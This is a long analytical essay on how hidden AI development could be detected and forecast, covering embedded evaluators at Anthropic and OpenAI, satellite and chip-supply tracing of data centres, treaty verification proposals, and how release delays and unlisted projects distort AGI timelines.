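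A completely secret intelligence explosion at a leading company seems unlikely, though secrecy becomes easier as AI does more of the work. Partial secrecy is much more plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic already say publicly that they are automating AI research, but outsiders can't independently check their claims about how far they have got.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies began to let outsiders check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

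METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

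METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, and including other developers' models lowers the measured speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

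Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

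Despite this limitation, the assessors told the public something that Anthropic had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report Anthropic published in August on the risks of its models with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

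In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey too small and vague to reveal much about the risk.

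OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. The law gives examiners their access, and their regulator can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and its main power is to publish. An assessor whose agreed scope is to measure the speed of research may also never hear about a model that another team is training for a different purpose.

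## Tracing chips and data centres to find unlisted projects

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in. Outsiders have fewer clues to a project that publishes nothing and lets nobody in. But if the project is training a frontier model, it probably needs a very large building, a lot of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Early writers on secret AGI instead imagined a few clever programmers with ordinary computers.

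The largest known AI data centre in late 2026 is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It has the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that this measure, called H100-equivalents, compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3.

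Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the supply chain for advanced chips is very narrow. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. A project missing from every list of laboratories and models could therefore still be visible as a building site or an order for chips.

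### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI usually finds data centres for its database by following up a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. When the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Its researchers have also found sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park and came across one owned by Amazon and another by Microsoft. These accidental finds suggest that there are more sites in places where nobody has looked.

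From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, but warehouses rarely combine these features: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, usually in rows of boxes with fans on top; backup generators along the walls; and an electrical substation nearby. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit. The application often gives their number and capacity, and may include blueprints.

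The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is a good example. Free, low-resolution images show when builders cleared the land and put roofs on. Sharper images show rows of cooling units with 24 fans each. Epoch AI uses the number of fans to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity gives a reasonable estimate of their power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

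Using Epoch AI's other figures, a reader can roughly reproduce the chip count. The total power of a site like this is about 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment, and an Nvidia B200 chip needs about 2.08 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and networking:

147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW for computing equipment

105 MW ÷ 2.08 kW = about 50,000 chips per building

Two buildings were probably running in September 2025, so the site would have had about 100,000 chips. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

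The method seems to work well for power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two fans each. A permit document implied about 212 MW. In other cases where a reference value was available, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The results can still be badly wrong if equipment is misidentified. The model once produced a figure of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because air-cooled condensers had been mistaken for cooling towers.

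In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips in a building, or the power they use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), accepts that the images can't show the chips inside a building, but argues that they are useful for checking what companies announce. At the two sites it studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, official statements did not always match what was happening on the ground. Heim and Pilz seem too pessimistic about power but mostly right about chips. Unless a company discloses what it has installed, Epoch AI has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

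### How much of the world is on the map

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). These sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then in customers' hands, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute by 16 September 2026. The latest figures are 99 sites and 46%.

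Chip sales provide a separate total to compare the map with, which the surveys of AGI projects never had. But that total is an estimate, and Epoch AI's 46% figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Most of the missing half is probably ordinary. Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, prioritises large ones, and says it may miss many below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

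China is a bigger gap. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Chinese sites can still be tracked in some detail, however. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch AI took the coloured blur of spinning fans, and in one case cars parked outside, as signs that individual buildings were operating. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW of computing power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

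Huawei had announced this site, so researchers knew where to look. Commercial images cost $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS, so searching all of China once without a tip would cost at least $140 million. Governments with their own satellites can search much more widely, but they rarely publish what they find.

### Following chips to their owners

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Nvidia does not publish a list of customers, but it regularly tells investors that a few large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks whether each company's capital spending could plausibly have paid for its share. It also allows for the discounts that the largest buyers get. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which Epoch AI assigns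 to them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. These figures include chips that the companies rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers can sometimes check the two databases against each other. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. The Abilene site accounts for about half of them, which is plausible for Oracle's largest project. If the satellite images had shown room for twice as many chips as Oracle seemed to have bought, either one of the estimates would have been wrong or the building would have held someone else's chips.

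Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, used the ownership figures to ask how many chips could be in hidden facilities. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and put 3.36 million in a category called "Other".

"Other" mostly means owners that Epoch AI has not listed individually. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies and a growing number of national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada. They also include well-known companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

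That last figure is a judgement, and small accounting mistakes could change it a lot. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The error had inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the entire remainder that might be hidden.

### What a million missing chips could mean

If a million H100-equivalents have no known owner, a hidden cluster built from them can't be larger than that. The limit rules out a secret data centre much bigger than any public one, unless a known owner is involved. But it doesn't show that a hidden cluster exists, because the same million could be spread across 1,000 ordinary businesses with 1,000 each, or be in warehouses waiting for installation.

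The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one unlisted data centre. Such a site would have to be roughly the size of Abilene, which needs 824 MW to run about a million H100-equivalents, and it would need similar cooling and electrical equipment. Several smaller clusters would be much easier to overlook.

The bound also does not cover chips whose owner is known but whose location is not. Epoch AI may have traced a chip to Microsoft without knowing which data centre it is in. Chips with known owners make up more than three-quarters of the total, but the map of data centres covers only about half of the world's compute. A large company could put 100,000 chips in an unannounced building, perhaps for a government customer, and none of them would be among the missing million.

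Smugglers divert large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

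Trade records can also help trace chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, the buyers may be hiding only the purchase. A Chinese company could use smuggled chips to run a chatbot that it openly advertises.

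Chips made in China could in principle supply a project that would not appear in Nvidia's accounts, but so far there are too few of them to change the totals much. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### How small is too small to see?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. The last column of this table adds how much training a data centre of each size could do in 100 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' peak speed.

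| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer might notice | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | 7 × 10²³ |

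A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a cluster of towers beside a building that small would look odd. A site with a tenth of that capacity has no towers, and its remaining equipment is the kind that supermarkets use.

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which an intelligence agency could examine one by one. There were probably 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of American businesses use electricity on a similar scale. If one hidden facility were among 20,000 buildings and a test wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, inspectors would have about 200 false alarms to investigate.

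A site near the limit of what satellites can find, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could match Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about three months. A container with 100 H100-equivalents could match the training compute of Llama 2 70B in about four months. Neither would be near the frontier by late 2026, but a well-hidden project could still do a lot of work in an inconspicuous building.

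The 10 MW limit rests on very little evidence. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres, which found every facility in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to establish how often it would overlook small sites in general. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

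These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. A state that planned a secret site from the start could suppress or disguise some of the signs that reveal ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They add that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain. Public research is probably weakest on this question because the people who know most about it work for governments.

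### What an agreement would add

Epoch AI can use only the information that companies, local authorities and satellite operators make available. Governments that signed an agreement to limit AI could demand much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals and divide enforcement into three jobs: monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect that finding undeclared chips will become impossible first as the limit on computing power falls.

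Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few factories can make them. If the tracking works, inspectors need to search only for chips acquired before the agreement began.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, would start tracing those older chips from several years of manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors would also check that places with a legitimate need for enormous amounts of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, are still using it for that purpose. Governments are less reluctant to share electricity data than most intelligence.

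*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment other than chips, since a hidden site would need much of that too. Inspectors could then use satellite images and local news reports to decide where to go. But it says these methods would probably have difficulty finding a hidden site with strong security.

How hard it is to detect a violation depends heavily on where governments set the limit. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. On the assumptions used in the table, a violator with 100 H100-equivalents in a container could exceed that limit in about five months. Two of the other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations. Exceeding that limit would take 100,000 H100-equivalents running for the same time, or 10,000 running for four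 years. The lower limit would prevent a larger number of dangerous models if everybody obeyed it, but violations would be far harder to detect.

A treaty might restrict research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of known chips, and three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher concedes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not really verification in the usual sense.

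Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and would offer them anonymity, money and possibly asylum for their families. The model is an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a closed state would take a much greater risk than an accountant in New York, so a large reward might not be enough.

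The list also includes interviews with researchers, sting operations and international search warrants. Surprise inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand one at short notice with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power, so it is hard to know whether a government would open a secret laboratory when asked. Polygraphs are on the list too, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

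Some checks on known chips could also catch a covert project indirectly. A small secret team might develop a new training method and then want to use it on a much larger cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the code for training runs on large declared clusters could notice the unpublished method. This would not help if the team had a big enough cluster of its own.

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem for restrictions on research. Researchers are currently one of the best ways to find them, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and a covert project would need to recruit some of them. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project will need chips but hardly any researchers, leaving fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle.

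### Cheaper training and scattered chips

AI data centres are becoming easier to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If this continued for five years, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 1 MW instead of 10, making it hard to distinguish from a hospital by its power use. Better algorithms further reduce the power a project needs.

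A project could also spread its training over several places. This used to be impractical because chips training the same model must constantly exchange data, but newer methods need much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between chips. It warns that if the trend continues, governments could lose the ability within a decade to detect frontier training by physical means. Milton Mueller, a critic of the whole approach, regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would mean controlling computers everywhere.

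Mueller's objection is strong against a treaty with a very low limit but weaker against one aimed at the frontier. Nobody has shown that scattered training can keep up with the largest data centres. Splitting 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 buildings makes each building inconspicuous, but the project still has to buy all the chips and find people to install and maintain them in 100 places. Sales records and informants would become more important as satellite images became less useful.

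Research needs even less hardware than training. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett that found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in big ones, so a project that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need many more chips to test its ideas.

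A hidden project also has to keep up with public ones. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled about every seven months. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been a tenth the size of the leading sites in mid-2024, but would be less than 1% the size of Colossus 2. Without a treaty, a small secret project falls further behind each year unless it discovers something its rivals have missed. A treaty that stopped the public frontier from advancing would remove this disadvantage, and the small clusters that are hardest to find would then matter most.

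### What a building does not reveal

Even a perfect map of data centres would not show whether their chips were training a new model, answering customers' questions or running research agents. During training, chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern, but this traffic stays inside the building.

It can be hard to find out who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the Nebraska site's owner, power, history and four types of chip, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google also rents chips to other companies and uses them for search and advertising, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is larger than the capacity of Colossus 2, even though DeepMind is one of the best-known AI laboratories in the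 world.

Tracing hardware is most likely to find a project that builds its own large site. A stealth company would normally rent chips, so the map would show only the chips' owner. An unreleased model could be training at Abilene or Omaha, and nothing visible from above would change. A classified programme might rent part of an ordinary commercial data centre, or, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, it might have its own buildings, which outsiders know about without knowing what they are for.

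## How hidden work distorts forecasts

Forecasters of AI progress rely mostly on models that outsiders can test, and a company may have had such a model for months before releasing it. Forecasters may also overlook a competitor that appears on no list. Both errors make AGI seem further away than it is. Rumours of secret breakthroughs can make it seem closer.

### How much a delay hides

If a capability doubles every *d* months and the public sees it *L* months late, the public underestimates it by this factor:

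hidden factor = 2^(L ÷ d)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a doubling time for an important capability, skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same separate coding agent ran them on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model scores 2 if it matches the best human attempt with half as much computing.

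The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a three-month delay hides a twofold increase and a six-month delay hides a fourfold increase. At that rate, an unreleased model three months ahead of Opus 5.5 would score about 4.6. Before December 2025, scores doubled every 14 months, so a three-month delay hid an increase of only 16%.

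The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so a six-month delay could hide an increase by a factor of 2.3 to 11.5. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. On that measure, a six-month delay hides an increase by a factor of 1.3. The two results are compatible, probably because improvements get harder to find as a run goes on, so a slightly better result can be worth many hours of computing.

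The problems also came with quick, clear scoring, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half.

### When the delay changes

Jaffe and Sherburn date each model by its release. If the delay before release is constant, this gives the right growth rate but puts every point on the curve a few months late.

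An error in the growth rate can change a forecast much more than a constant delay can. Correcting for a constant three-month delay would move the forecast date by only about three months. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a different growth rate in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, replacing Daniel Kokotajlo's figure for how fast this kind of skill improves with their own estimate. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, about 19 months earlier. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the recent trend continues and also holds for frontier research.

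A changing delay is more serious because it distorts the growth rate itself. Suppose a capability really doubles every six months. If companies shorten the delay from seven months to one over the course of a year, the public sees 18 months of progress in 12, and the doubling time looks like four months. If the delay grows from one month to seven, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, and the doubling time looks like a year. A leading company that began to hide its work could therefore make progress appear to slow even as it sped up.

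Faster releases can't explain the acceleration in TasteVal, though. If the true doubling time had stayed at 14 months, the public would have had to see 42 months of progress in nine months, so the release delay would have had to start at 33 months or more.

### How long is the delay?

Companies rarely publish the date they finished training a model. Epoch AI says only that the announcement often comes weeks or months later. For several well-known models, outsiders can find a date by which some version existed.

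| Model | Earliest evidence | Announcement or release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial training finished, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers had access, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers had access, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
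| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff had access, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Signs of "critical" cyber ability, 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the figure for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen had an AI model compile the testing dates and spot-checked the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the date when staff began using an early version.

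The table's rows measure different things, so the apparent shortening of delays may not be real. Outside testers may receive a model long after staff do, so the gaps for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are minimums. The two longest gaps include a lot of development. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), so the finished product did not exist in August 2022.

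An executive's remark can be even more ambiguous. In January 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and another in October, so the delay between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

A release may not completely close the gap between what a lab has built and what the public can see. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from testers. For example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to attempt one of the eight TasteVal problems.

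Buck and Anders guess that the inside information from working at a frontier company is as useful as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. This is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. Their estimate covers safety methods and company plans as well as model abilities, and they are not very sure of it.

Averages based on released models also omit models that are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Its staff were using the model heavily for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

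Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, which is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so scores on this test do not rise steadily with each new model. Still, a company's best internal model could be a month ahead in general ability and much further ahead at work that speeds up research.

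### Competitors missing from the list

In the simplest model of missing competitors, every project has the same small, constant chance of success each year (a constant hazard), independent of the others. The expected wait for the first success is then 1 divided by the sum of the projects' yearly rates.

If the 72 projects in the 2020 survey had a combined rate of 0.1 successes a year, the expected wait would be ten years. Six more hidden projects, the number Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed, would raise the rate to 0.108 and shorten the wait to 9.2 years. In general, the true wait is the apparent wait multiplied by the list's coverage. At the first survey's coverage of 64%, an apparent wait of ten years would mean a true wait of 6.4 years.

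This error affects only forecasters who start from a rate per project. Forecasters who extrapolate from test scores don't count projects, so an incomplete list doesn't affect their forecasts.

The effect is also smaller if the chance of success is rising. If every project's success rate doubles each year because the whole field is improving, doubling the number of projects would bring the first success forward by only about a year. Adding six projects to 72 would bring it forward by about six weeks.

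A two-person start-up is less likely than OpenAI to build AGI. If a project's chance depends on its computing power, small hidden projects hardly matter. The table starts again from a ten-year wait and adds 72 hidden projects, as many as the survey listed. Together, these hidden projects own 1% of all the computing power.

| What success depends on | Expected wait | Chance that a hidden project is first |
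|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 5 years | 50% |
| Computing power | 9.9 years | 1% |
| Four-fifths computing power, one-fifth number of projects | 8.3 years | 17% |

In the last row, a new method could make AGI cheap to build. If a fifth of the listed projects' combined chance of building AGI comes from finding such a method, and every team is equally likely to find it, the hidden projects matter to the forecast again.

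A large hidden project could modestly affect forecasts even without a new method. If one project owned all of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that researchers can't trace, it would have about 5% of the world's total and would cut the wait from ten years to 9.5. The effect would be larger if the project used all its chips for research, because the listed companies also need theirs to serve customers.

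The possibility of a new method that needs little compute should be taken seriously, because Peter Barnett found that small experiments produced many of the innovations in recent models. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions in their test, along with about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, and it found none with a component new to the scientific literature. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

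Unreleased models make the leading companies' advantage even larger. In Jaffe and Sherburn's framework, choosing experiments twice as efficiently has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for them. A company with a secret model that chooses experiments twice as efficiently as any public one could therefore do twice as much research as forecasters would estimate from its chips. A small hidden project would probably have to use public models, so for now forecasters should probably worry more about known companies' unreleased work than about unknown companies.

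### Rumours and inflated claims

Forecasters who know that companies hide their best work may be too quick to believe rumours of a breakthrough. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The project, known as Q*, was real, and Buck and Anders treat it as an early form of o1. The o1 released ten months later was an important advance in reasoning, but far less alarming than the rumour.

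Model 2 is a more recent example. Anthropic told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains without intending to release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a website that monitors AI incidents, said instead that Anthropic would not release the model because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thinks danger is one plausible reason among several, so the summary could be right. But anyone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had confirmed that the model was too dangerous to release.

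Accurate figures can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. By that estimate, a true fourfold gain would mean that progress had already sped up a great deal. But Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed.

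The two estimates are so far apart that the fourfold figure is very weak evidence about the pace of progress. The figure may also be too high. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it noted that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

The choice of test can also determine whether a model looks like a breakthrough. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's public index put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic work. If so, both results could be correct, but a headline about the first would suggest a sudden leap in every ability.

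Forecasters can also count the same hidden progress twice. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores in April 2026, when only selected partners could use it. A forecaster who included those scores and then added several months of progress to allow for unreleased models would have corrected twice for much of the delay before release. Governments have made more serious mistakes of this kind about rival states, as when the Allies overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project.

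### Questions that wait for an announcement

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A company could devise and test such a system in secret, and the question would stay open until the company announced it. A forecaster who expects success in January 2029 and an announcement seven months later should answer August 2029. Anyone who takes this answer as the date of AGI will date it seven months too late, even if the forecast is exactly right.

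The answer to a forecasting question can be "no" even if a company succeeds before the deadline. Suppose the question is whether a company will announce AGI by the end of 2029. If a company achieves it that October but says nothing until February, the answer is no. If success is equally likely at any time of year and the delay is always six months, half of the successes in the final year would be announced too late to count.

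AGI may also already exist without having been announced. Suppose successes occur at a constant rate of 0.2 a year and always become public after exactly six months. On any day without an announcement, there is nearly a 10% chance that somebody succeeded in the previous six months. If some successes never become public, the chance that AGI already exists is higher and grows over time.

A question that accepted any announcement could resolve too early. It would have resolved when Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The Metaculus question avoids this by requiring the system to pass specified tests. Forecasting sites could also ask a separate question about when the first success will occur, and settle it later from company records. The difference between the two forecasts would show how long a delay people expected between a success and its disclosure, though a success that was never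 disclosed would still go uncounted.

### Will the gap stay short?

Buck and Anders think competition now forces companies to release new models quickly, and that OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months again. Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models in 2026 were only four months behind the best closed ones on average. A company that withheld its best models for much longer than that would risk losing customers to free alternatives.

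Methods also spread quickly. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and its rivals work out how, copy the method and catch up. The rivals start after the laboratory has released a model, so the cycle is weaker evidence about methods that a company uses only internally, although employees who change jobs can spread those methods.

A company that wants to pull far ahead will probably need more researchers and chips, and outsiders can look for signs of both in job moves, company accounts and building sites. But spending shows only that a company is trying to get ahead, and it would be a less reliable sign of progress if the company found a method that needed less computing power.

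Leaks help, but they may not come early. *Claude Mythos*, a personal blog post by alexcloudstar (2026), says that an accidental data leak revealed the model nine days before Anthropic confirmed it. At the time of the leak, staff had been using the model for about 33 days.

Competition would also be a much weaker reason to release models if one company got well ahead. Buck and Anders expect that a leader whose AI was speeding up its research would feel less pressure to release its models. Even if it released a model promptly, it might keep its advantage, because its researchers would have had more practice using the model. The Rundown AI suggests that this advantage could compound if their work also improves later models.

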